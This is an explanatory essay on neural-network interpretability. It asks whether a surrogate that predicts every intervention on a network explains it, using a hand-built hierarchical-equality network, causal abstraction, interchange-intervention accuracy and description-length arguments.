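# Does a model that predicts every intervention on a neural network explain the network?

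## Networks as causal models, and what it means to intervene on one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Anyone who has the network's file can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the network again. They can therefore test a proposed account of the network by checking whether it predicts the effect of each change. The question is whether an account that always passes this test explains the network, given that an exact copy of the network would also pass.

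Access of this kind is unusual in science. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin by imagining researchers who could record any activity in a living brain and alter it with limitless precision. Many philosophers and psychologists have held that such researchers would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers do have this access to artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power, but explanations have not simply followed. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single giant mathematical function, but that this description would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

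Much of this literature takes its idea of explanation from the philosopher Jim Woodward. On his account, to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on, and so to answer what-if questions about how it would have differed had something else been different. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) uses the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The formula for the field shows how it would change with more charge on the wire or at a greater distance from it, and the same law gives the field for a wire bent into a circle. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. A barometer reading, by contrast, does not explain a storm. The two go together, but moving the needle by hand neither brings on a storm nor prevents one. Woodward treats the ability to answer a range of what-if questions as both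 necessary and sufficient for explanation. Taken at face value, that standard supports counting a model that predicts every intervention as an explanation, even if some explanations go deeper than others.

### Units as variables, weights as mechanisms

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, you can run the model by starting from the inputs and working forward until every variable has a value.

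A feed-forward network, in which signals pass from layer to layer and never back, already has this form. Each unit is a variable. Its mechanism multiplies every value the unit receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The mechanisms in a neural network's causal model are the operations the computer carries out, whereas a causal model of an economy is a hypothesis, and economists can argue about which way its arrows point. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with the weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and set with perfect precision. It also points out that, in one obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep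 learning model. We still lack a version of those facts that people can follow.

### A network with thirteen variables

The following sections use an example network from Geiger, Harding and Icard, who chose its weights by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Its task is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" if they match in only one pair.

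Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s because it requires recognising a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons and the other primates tested have not. Some cognitive scientists took such tasks as evidence that a mind needs symbols, and doubted that neural networks could generalise correctly on them.

The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has units h₁ to h₄, the second has units k₁ to k₄, and the output is y. Each of the nine hidden and output units has four incoming weights, so the network has 36 weights.

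| Unit | Weights on the four values from the layer below | What the unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, −1, 0, 0 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
| h₂ | −1, 1, 0, 0 | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| h₃ | 0, 0, 1, −1 | ReLU(x₃ − x₄) |
| h₄ | 0, 0, −1, 1 | ReLU(x₄ − x₃) |
| k₁ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) |
| k₂ | −1, −1, 1, 1 | ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂) |
| k₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) |
| k₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(h₃ + h₄) |
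| y | 1, 1, −0.99, −0.99 | ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄) |

An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

In the input 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ. The first hidden layer is also 1, 0, 1, 0. In the second layer, k₁ and k₂ are both 0 because the two differences cancel, while k₃ and k₄ are both 1. The output unit adds 0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 to get −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network correctly answers "yes".

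If we change the last input so that the network receives 1, 0, 1, 1, the second pair matches. The first hidden layer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above zero, so the answer is "no".

The whole network reduces to one line. Let a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|. At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, and their sum is a; in the same way h₃ and h₄ add up to b. The units k₁ and k₂ then add up to |a − b|, and k₃ and k₄ hold a and b themselves. So

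y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

Text versions of the paper show the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. This must be an error, because with positive weights the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give 1.98 and so "no", although both pairs differ. The example simplifies a larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, and the formula under that network's weights includes the minus signs.

These two weights are unnecessary for inputs of 0 and 1. If they are set to zero, the output becomes |a − b|, which still gives the right answer. They matter when both pairs differ by unequal amounts. For the input 3, 0, 1, 0, a = 3 and b = 1, so |a − b| alone would be 2 and the answer would be a wrong "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the sum below zero and changes the answer back to "yes". The larger network needs this correction because it represents each shape by a pair of arbitrary numbers, and two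 different shapes can be any distance apart. The correction fails if both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other, because the formula then gives an output above zero, which is the wrong answer.

### Setting a value from outside

An intervention sets a variable or replaces its mechanism from outside, while leaving the other mechanisms alone. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant, so the variable stops responding to the layer below, and everything downstream runs as before on the new value. If the input is 1, 0, 1, 0 and someone holds h₃ at 0, the first hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. This is the same state that the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produced, so the output is again 0.01, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no" although the input has not changed. A milder intervention might give h₃ a different rule, such as one that also responds to x₁.

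Woodward sets conditions on what counts as an intervention on X for testing whether X affects Y. The change in X must be due entirely to the intervention. The intervention must affect Y, if at all, only through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. These conditions rule out the mistake of concluding that a barometer's needle causes storms, when falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. The conditions can be very hard to satisfy outside the laboratory, but in a network they are met almost automatically, because overwriting h₃ changes only h₃ and whatever h₃ feeds into.

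A hard intervention can set h₁ and h₂ both to 5, a state that no input could produce. It is unclear whether the network's behaviour in such a state bears on how it normally works. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that use values arising in the model.

Interchange interventions, also known as activation patching, follow that rule. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of some internal variable, then runs it on another input, the base, while holding that variable at the recorded value. Suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 0, the source is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the experimenter transplants the units h₁ and h₂ together. Both units are 0 on the source because its first pair matches. Holding them at 0 in the base run makes the first hidden layer 0, 0, 1, 0. In the next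 layer, k₂ and k₄ are 1 and the other two units are 0, so the output is 0.01, which means "no". The network computes what it would for a matching first pair and a differing second pair, although the base input contains no matching pair.

### The circuit, and the map that ties it to the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a much simpler causal model of what this network does, a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. Four binary variables, A₁ to A₄, hold the input. One gate compares A₁ with A₂ and outputs B₁. Another compares A₃ with A₄ and outputs B₂. The last compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs C, the answer, where 1 means "yes". Most people would solve the task this way on paper, checking whether each pair matches and then whether the two results agree.

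The circuit has seven variables and the network has thirteen, so comparing them requires an alignment map, a function that maps the network's internal states to values of the circuit's variables. Each Aᵢ takes the value of xᵢ. B₁ is 1 when h₁ equals h₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ depends on h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 when y is zero or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

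Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simpler causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matched interventions. Write τ for the alignment map, applied to a complete state of the network, and ω for the corresponding translation of interventions. The circuit is then a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the circuit under ω(i).

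Altering the network, running it and translating the result into the circuit's terms must give the same result as translating the alteration first and then running the altered circuit.

We can use the transplant described earlier as a test. On the base input 1, 0, 1, 0, the circuit has B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. On the source input, B₁ is 1. If we carry that value over to the base run, the last gate compares 1 with 0 and gives C = 0, which means "no", the same answer the network gave.

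One trial proves little, but here we can check every possible trial. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to pair a base with a source for B₁, 256 for B₂, and 4,096 ways to choose a base and a source for each variable. The network's output depends on the first hidden layer only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. With binary inputs, each sum is 0 or 1, so the 4,608 cases reduce to four.

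| B₁ | B₂ | C in the circuit | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | y in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 (yes) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (no) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 (no) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 (no) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 (yes) |

The agreement is perfect, but it covers only the interventions that the map can translate. Suppose the input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and we force h₁ and h₂ both to 1. The two units are equal, so the rule for B₁, read literally, makes the first pair "the same", and the circuit outputs "yes". The network adds the two values, treats the sum as a difference of 2, and outputs 0.02, which means "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this contradiction because their maps are partial. The type of abstraction they claim for the circuit restricts interventions to settings that actually occur in the network across its inputs, and no input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. The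 circuit also can't predict what would happen if k₃ were 0, because it has no variable for k₃.

### Counting the matches

A network that learned its weights from data is unlikely to match a high-level model exactly, so researchers usually report a score. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions whose outcome the high-level model predicts correctly. The circuit scores 100% on the network in the running example. Researchers also use IIA for far larger networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, computes it over a data set of input pairs.

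IIA is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, and the two are equal if every source is the same as its base. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, a network that adds three numbers might first add two of them and store the subtotal in a certain hidden unit. Correct sums don't show that it does this, because a network could compute them another way. To test it, we can run the network on 1, 3, 5 while holding that unit at the value it had on 4, 5, 6. If the unit stores the subtotal, the output should be (4 + 5) + 5 = 14. According to the post, models with perfect behavioural accuracy can still have imperfect IIA.

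The network in our running example shows how a wrong hypothesis lowers IIA. Suppose someone claimed that h₁ carries the result for the first pair without h₂. The network still answers all 16 inputs correctly, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. But h₁ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it reads 0, 1, so transplanting only h₁ often fails to transfer the relation. The circuit's prediction holds in 176 of the 256 pairings of base and source, an IIA of about 69%.

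*PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for finding the right units to align, cautions that high IIA supports a correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. One can test every pair of the small circuit's 16 inputs, but only a sample of the pairs for a language model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA uses only the high-level model's final output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. This objection applies even to the small circuit. Replacing its first two gates with gates that output 1 when their inputs differ leaves the last gate's answer unchanged in every case, so the altered circuit also scores 100%. The change is harmless here, since it only affects whether a 1 stands for "same" or "different", but IIA would also fail to detect any larger difference that never reached the output.

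## Interventional accuracy and the case of the exact copy

An IIA score depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated, such as which interventions they try and which high-level models they consider. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a framework that makes these choices explicit. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

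### How to score a surrogate

The framework treats an explanation as a surrogate, a model that stands in for the network when someone has a question about it. To score a surrogate, we have to specify three things:

- a distribution μ over causal questions, such as "What would the output be if h₃ were 0?";
- a set of admissible surrogates, which might contain circuits, simple classifiers or parts of the network;
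- an error measure D, which compares a surrogate's answer with the true one.

Write C for the network together with the inputs on which we want to explain it. The true answer to a question q is q(C), and the answer from a surrogate e is S_e(q). The expected error of the surrogate is then

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))], with q drawn from μ.

Interventional accuracy is fidelity on questions about interventions. A surrogate has perfect interventional accuracy over μ when all the questions in μ concern interventions and L(e) = 0.

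IIA equals 1 − L(e) when the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The admissible surrogates in this case are the possible alignments between a chosen high-level model and the network. The mistaken hypothesis that h₁ alone carries the result for the first pair had an IIA of about 69%, so its expected error is about 0.31.

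Other common scores, such as probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness, also fit. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal values, and the questions used to score it involve no intervention. For circuit faithfulness, the admissible surrogates are parts of the network, and each question is what the output would be if someone disabled everything outside the chosen part.

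Suppose the admissible surrogates include an exact copy of the network. We can carry out any intervention on the copy that we could carry out on the original, and both will end up in the same state. Therefore S_copy(q) = q(C) for every question q. Any reasonable error measure is zero when the two answers are identical, so L(copy) = 0. Since errors can't be negative, no surrogate can have a lower error than the copy.

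This proof assumes nothing about μ, so changing the questions can never count against the copy. Adding questions helps the copy, because other surrogates may fail on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer sets of interventions as the main remedy when several incompatible mechanisms could each account for the same behaviour. That may help us choose between two circuits, but it also favours the copy. If the questions cover every unit's value under every setting of the units below it, a surrogate with no error has to reproduce every mechanism in the network.

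Copying also fails the "dead salmon" test that gives the paper its name. The paper uses the term for cases where a method returns an explanation of a system that we know contains no relevant mechanism. Copying a network with random weights produces a surrogate with zero error, just as copying a trained network does.

The score does not exclude an exact copy of the network, so the copy can be excluded only by limiting which surrogates are allowed, which is sensible in both of the following cases. The paper describes surrogates as "simpler computational descriptions" and treats interpretability as a form of model compression, which would exclude the copy. In an IIA experiment, the researcher picks the high-level model in advance and has no reason to pick the network itself.

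### The argument that the copy explains

The case for treating interventional accuracy as sufficient for explanation is short:

1. To explain how something behaves is to answer what-if questions about it.
2. The surrogate correctly answers every what-if question about the network.
3. Therefore, the surrogate explains the network.

Woodward's account of explanation supports the opening premise. Geiger and colleagues take a broadly similar view and also expect an explanation to make some control over the outcome possible, at least in principle. A copy is an especially good guide to control, because anyone can test a change on the copy before making it on the original.

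The copy objection depends on the conclusion being absurd. If a copy explains the network, so does the network's own file, and everyone who has the file already has a complete explanation. Researchers would have had nothing left to explain about any language model once its training finished. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject a premise or show that the argument depends on an unclear term.

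### Four surrogates for the small network

We can see what the argument implies by applying it to four surrogates for the network with thirteen variables.

The copy consists of the 36 weights and the rule for each unit. It correctly predicts the effects of interventions that we can't represent in the XNOR circuit. For example, running the copy with k₁ held at 0 shows that the answer changes from "no" to "yes" on the four inputs in which the first pair differs and the second matches, and that the other twelve answers stay the same.

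A table of answers to the 4,608 interchange interventions has one row for each, ending in "yes" or "no", and its error on them is zero. We might also ask about other interventions. On inputs of 0 and 1, every hidden unit is always either 0 or 1, so we could leave each of the eight hidden units alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1. With 16 inputs, the table would then need 16 × 3⁸ = 104,976 rows. It could be shortened only so far without introducing errors, but the full table is far longer than that limit, since the network gives the same answers from 36 weights. If we can hold units at any number, no finite table is long enough.

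A trained predictor is another network that learns from examples to predict the outcomes of interventions. Suppose we train one on the 4,608 cases until it gets them all right. Unlike the table, it will also produce answers for cases outside this set, but its perfect score doesn't guarantee that those answers are correct. It need not contain anything that corresponds to h₁ or to a matching pair. If we tried to find out how it makes its predictions, we would face the same problem we had with the original network.

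*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares black boxes of this kind to oracles, because they give predictions without reasons. Its example is an AI system that recommends a stock. An investor might trust the recommendation because earlier ones turned out well, but still not know what makes the business a good investment. Similarly, our only reason to believe the predictor's next answer is that its earlier answers were right.

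The XNOR circuit consists of three gates and an alignment map. It also has zero error on the 4,608 interchange interventions, but it has no variable for k₁.

| Surrogate | What it contains | Error on the 4,608 interchange interventions | Answer when k₁ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 36 weights and the rule for each unit | 0 | Correct |
| Table of answers | One row per question | 0 | Correct, if the table has the rows |
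| Trained predictor | Its own weights | 0, if training succeeds | No guarantee |
| XNOR circuit | Three gates and an alignment map | 0 | None |

If interventional accuracy is all that matters, the four surrogates explain the network equally well on the 4,608 questions. On any larger set, the copy would then explain it better than the circuit does, although most people would rank the circuit higher.

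The Stanford AI Lab post on causal abstraction suggests why. It says that walking through a network's operations is one way to explain it, and is useful in the classroom, but doesn't answer the questions that usually lead people to ask for an explanation, such as whether a model is robust to certain inputs or treats all groups fairly. A comparable question about the small network is whether its answer ever depends on which items match, not just on whether they match. Someone with the copy would have to run all 16 inputs and look for a counterexample, but the circuit shows that the last gate receives only B₁ and B₂, which record only whether each pair matches.

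### A learned predictor for a language model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained predictors of this kind for Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They paired incomplete factual sentences about different subjects, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They ran the model on both, copied an internal vector from the Rome run into the same place in the Paris run, and recorded whether the model's most likely completion changed and what it became.

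To get enough cases in which the output changed, they divided the model's layers into four blocks and patched a whole block at a time, using the average of the vectors in that block. They also sampled the data so that half of the patches changed the completion.

Each predictor is itself a language model. It receives a written question about the patch and the patched vector, which takes the place of a word's representation. Li and colleagues trained it to describe the outcome in words, such as that the completion changes to "Italy". They call the predictor an explainer and its outputs explanations.

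| Predictor of patches to Qwen3-8B | Whole outcome correct | Whether the output changes (F1 score) | Content of the output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. If we count every outcome that is not fully correct as an error, the best predictor has an expected error of 0.36.

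Li and colleagues focus mainly on the gap between the two trained models, which they take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. They found a larger gap when they trained the models to predict the effect of removing a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B got the whole outcome right in 83.4% of cases about itself, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

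These results are impressive for models that had almost no such ability before training. But as explanations, the predictors compare badly with an exact copy, because each is about as large as the model it predicts and much less accurate than a copy would be. Even an error-free predictor would only tell a researcher the outcome of one patch at a time, which the researcher could also learn by carrying out the patch. The main gain would be speed. Li and colleagues describe these answers as a fast way to get at a model's internals, and say that in high-stakes settings people must always check them against more rigorous techniques.

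### Which interventions count as "every intervention"

The sufficiency argument also relies on the word "every", which is less clear than it looks. Read literally, the circuit fails when someone sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1, a state that no input produces.

The circuit and the network disagree on all 16 inputs. The circuit treats two equal units as a matching pair, so if the second pair also matches, it outputs "yes" while the network outputs "no". If the second pair differs, the network's final sum is 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network outputs "yes" while the circuit outputs "no".

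We could partly repair this by changing the map so that B₁ is 1 only when h₁ and h₂ are both 0, with a matching rule for B₂. The new map agrees with the old one in every state that an input produces, so the circuit keeps its IIA of 100%. The circuit also gives the right answer when both units are 1, but it fails for larger values. If h₁ and h₂ are both 100 and the second pair differs, the network outputs 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no", but the circuit outputs "yes".

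The table below shows the expected error on questions that set all four units of the first hidden layer. In the two finite sets, every setting counts equally.

| Settings of h₁ to h₄ | Number of settings | Circuit, with B = 1 if the two units are equal | Circuit, with B = 1 if both units are 0 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that some input produces | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit at 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
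| Any non-negative numbers | Infinite | Some errors | Some errors | 0 |

The claim that a surrogate predicts every intervention therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which interventions count. Geiger and colleagues restrict interventions to states that occur on some input, which is reasonable if we want to know how the network normally works.

However, it is not always obvious which interventions this rules out. h₁ and h₂ each take the value 1 on some inputs, but never on the same input. Ordinary activation patching can still produce that combination. If the base is 0, 1, 0, 0 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, transplanting h₁ alone makes both units 1. Geiger and colleagues avoid this because their abstraction treats h₁ and h₂ as a group that corresponds to B₁, so an intervention has to set them together. But this grouping is part of the hypothesis we want to test. The hypothesis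 therefore helps determine which interventions we use to test it, and a critic who groups the units differently will use different ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare their distribution of questions instead of leaving it to convention. Declaring it lets readers see which questions a score covers, though it doesn't tell researchers which distribution to choose. The paper also warns that two incompatible explanations can both have a high IIA.

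### Replies to the copy objection

Some philosophers would deny that answering what-if questions is always enough to explain a system. Mechanists hold that an explanation of how a system works must describe how its parts and their activities produce its behaviour. They object to phenomenal models, which describe a system's inputs and outputs, and the factors that modulate them, but none of the relevant causal structure inside. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, compare these models to the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only redescribes what we wanted to explain.

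This doesn't mean that every explanation must describe a mechanism. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps explain why the balloon popped, because it shows what difference the heating made. They call this an etiological explanation, which cites earlier causes. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact more precisely. Answering that question requires a constitutive explanation, which describes what happens inside the gas. Siegel and Craver accept Woodward's account of what makes a cause relevant, and see the mechanist view as an extension of it.

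On this view, a table that lists only the 16 inputs and the network's answers is a phenomenal model. It can help explain why the answer changed when someone switched x₄ from 0 to 1, but it can't explain how the network computes its answers. The objection is weaker against the larger table of interventions, whose rows name hidden units and show what depends on them. Mechanists require a constitutive explanation to reveal some details of the mechanism, and this table arguably does.

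The copy easily meets the requirement because it contains the whole mechanism. Siegel and Craver deny that a model becomes more explanatory just by including more detail. But their requirement sets only a minimum, so it gives no reason to rate a model lower for including everything.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard, which the copy also meets. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's at each layer. The copy is explanatorily faithful because it matches the network at every layer. A table of inputs and outputs fails because it has no intermediate values. The circuit has variables for the first hidden layer but none for the second.

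Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the sufficiency argument within limits. If we want to explain one precisely defined input–output mapping, in one artefact at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more we could demand than the causal explanation an abstraction provides. This seems to cover the copy too, because every causal model is an abstraction of itself, under the map that leaves each variable unchanged. It also seems to cover the table of 16 inputs, which we can treat as a causal model with one variable for the input and one for the output. But Geiger and colleagues add that we almost never want to explain something so narrow, since we usually also care about unseen inputs, further training and tasks that nobody has fully specified. They also deny that every true claim about which algorithm a network implements is deeply explanatory.

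Another reply is that the copy does explain the network, but poorly. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the full trace of a network's computation on a given input the "straightforward explanation". Our layer-by-layer calculation for the input 1, 0, 1, 0 was a trace of this kind. Every network has such a trace for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does on that input.

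Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a valid explanation because it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, follows an unbroken chain of causes and makes testable predictions. To decide whether it is also a good explanation, they assess it against explanatory virtues, properties they regard as reliable signs of truth. The trace does well on accuracy, precision and consistency, but badly on simplicity, because it doesn't compress the weights, and on unification, because it treats every input separately. They also find that it makes no novel predictions, uses no general laws and is too easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight typically has little effect on the network's performance.

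Not all of these criticisms apply to a copy that we can run. A copy of the small network gives the correct output for the input 3, 0, 1, 0, which is not among the 16 binary inputs, so it predicts new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue fruitfulness and measure it by how probable an explanation makes data that were unavailable when someone devised it. An exact copy would score perfectly on new data about the network's behaviour.

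Whether the copy is easy to vary depends on what we want it to predict. The two weights of −0.99 could take any value above −1 and up to 0 without changing an answer on the 16 inputs, so they look arbitrary if we only want those answers. But they affect the results of some interventions. If we set them to 0, hold h₁ and h₂ at 1 and choose a second pair that differs, the output becomes 1 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

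The complaint about simplicity is much harder to answer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi ultimately base their verdict on it. They remark that if we didn't require simplicity, we could treat the network itself as the causal model and would have no use for a complicated abstraction of it. A reader with unlimited time and memory might not mind the lack of compression, but anyone else would still have to find the patterns themselves.

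They also link the straightforward explanation to brute-force proof, which establishes how well a network performs by running it on every input. This is easy when there are 16 inputs but infeasible for a language model. Even for the small network, we could reduce 4,608 interventions to four cases only because we had noticed that the output depends on the first hidden layer through just two sums. The copy's output depends on its first hidden layer in the same way, but someone could have the copy for years without noticing this.

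## Compression: how short an accurate explanation can be

The copy's main weakness as an explanation is that it is as long as the network. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. The small network's 36 weights take 1,152 bits if we store each as a 32-bit number. But the weights have only four distinct values (1, 0, −1 and −0.99), so a language that lists those values in advance needs two bits per weight, or 72 bits in total.

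The choice of description language matters less for large objects. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a program of fixed length can translate one into the other, so switching languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of that program. A difference of a few thousand bits is large for a network with 36 weights but negligible for one with billions.

A description can also be short because it is wrong or leaves things out. The two-part code charges for this by adding the cost of corrections. If M is a model and D is the data it should account for, the total length is

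L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data exactly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, describe the second term as the model's total surprise at the data. An outcome to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a certainty costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. The model compresses the data if the total is less than L(D), the length of the data written out without a model.

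We can try this on the mistaken hypothesis that h₁ alone carries the result for the first pair. Transplanting h₁ gives 256 outcomes, half of them "yes", so listing them takes 256 bits. The hypothesis predicts 176 correctly, and correcting the other 80 takes about 229 bits. That saves 27 bits, which is probably fewer than we need to write down the hypothesis. If we transplant h₁ and h₂ together, the circuit predicts all 256 outcomes, so we need no corrections.

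### Why full accuracy blocks compression

If a surrogate correctly predicts the value of each unit under every setting of the units that feed it, we can calculate the network's weights from its predictions. To find the weight w on one connection, we set the receiving unit's other inputs to 0 and get two predictions of the receiving unit's value, one with the sending unit set to 1 and one with it set to −1. These predictions are ReLU(w) and ReLU(−w), and subtracting the second from the first gives w. For the connection from k₃ to y, the predictions are 0 and 0.99, so the weight is −0.99. Recovering the whole network takes two predictions per weight, or 72 in total.

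A short program could ask these questions and record the answers. If the program takes c bits, then the surrogate and the program together are a complete description of the mechanisms. Their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such description, which we can call L*. Therefore

L(surrogate) ≥ L* − c.

The argument also applies to other kinds of units, because a unit's mechanism is fully specified by its output for each setting of its inputs. A surrogate that correctly predicts the result of every intervention can be no shorter than the best lossless compression of the network.

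The shortest accurate explanation is sometimes much shorter than the network's file, as when the small network shrank from 1,152 bits to 72. But fewer than one in 500 of all possible n-bit files can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are 2ⁿ such files and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that short. Trained weights are not random, so this count doesn't tell us how far a particular network will compress.

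The bound disappears if the surrogate only has to predict final outputs. When every item is 0 or 1, the small network outputs "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. This rule is shorter than the three-gate circuit and correct on all 16 inputs. But it treats the four items alike, so it doesn't show that the network compares them in pairs, and it has no variables to match to h₁ and h₂. The rule can also fail if we extend it to other whole numbers by asking whether their sum is even. For the input 2, 0, 1, 1, it gives "yes", whereas the network correctly gives "no".

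How much we can shorten an explanation by ignoring the inside of a network depends on the network's architecture. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares stacks of layers with and without ReLU. For example, if a network has ten layers of 100 units each, with 10,000 weights per layer and no ReLU, we can multiply the layers together to get one layer of 10,000 weights that gives the same outputs as the original 100,000. With ReLU between the layers, we can't do this. Even without ReLU, predicting interventions on the middle layers requires all ten.

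### Understanding as compression

Some researchers see compression as the essence of understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed a similar view in a 2019 paper. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it, people who understand something better can generate more information about it from less stored information.

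Queloz and Beckmann's main example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. Using these laws, we can describe a planet's orbit with a few numbers and calculate positions that Brahe never observed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to interpretability by defining structure as compressibility. They argue that networks that generalise must have learned structure from their training data, and that a good explanation should expose it. In their work on explanatory virtues, they distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves its log-accuracy minus its complexity. When both are measured in bits, this score is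 the negative of the two-part code length.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the internal states of a larger network as combinations of "features" from a big dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a network's internal states to a friend. We send the dictionary once and then, for each state, say which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per state is at most about

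L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Sending the 768 numbers of the original state at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one feature active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin over this dictionary than in the published figures.

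These figures leave out the bits needed to send the autoencoder's dictionary and to correct its errors. The dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the original states, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. But it accounts for only 93% of the variance in GPT-2's states, and a full two-part code would include the bits needed to restore the rest.

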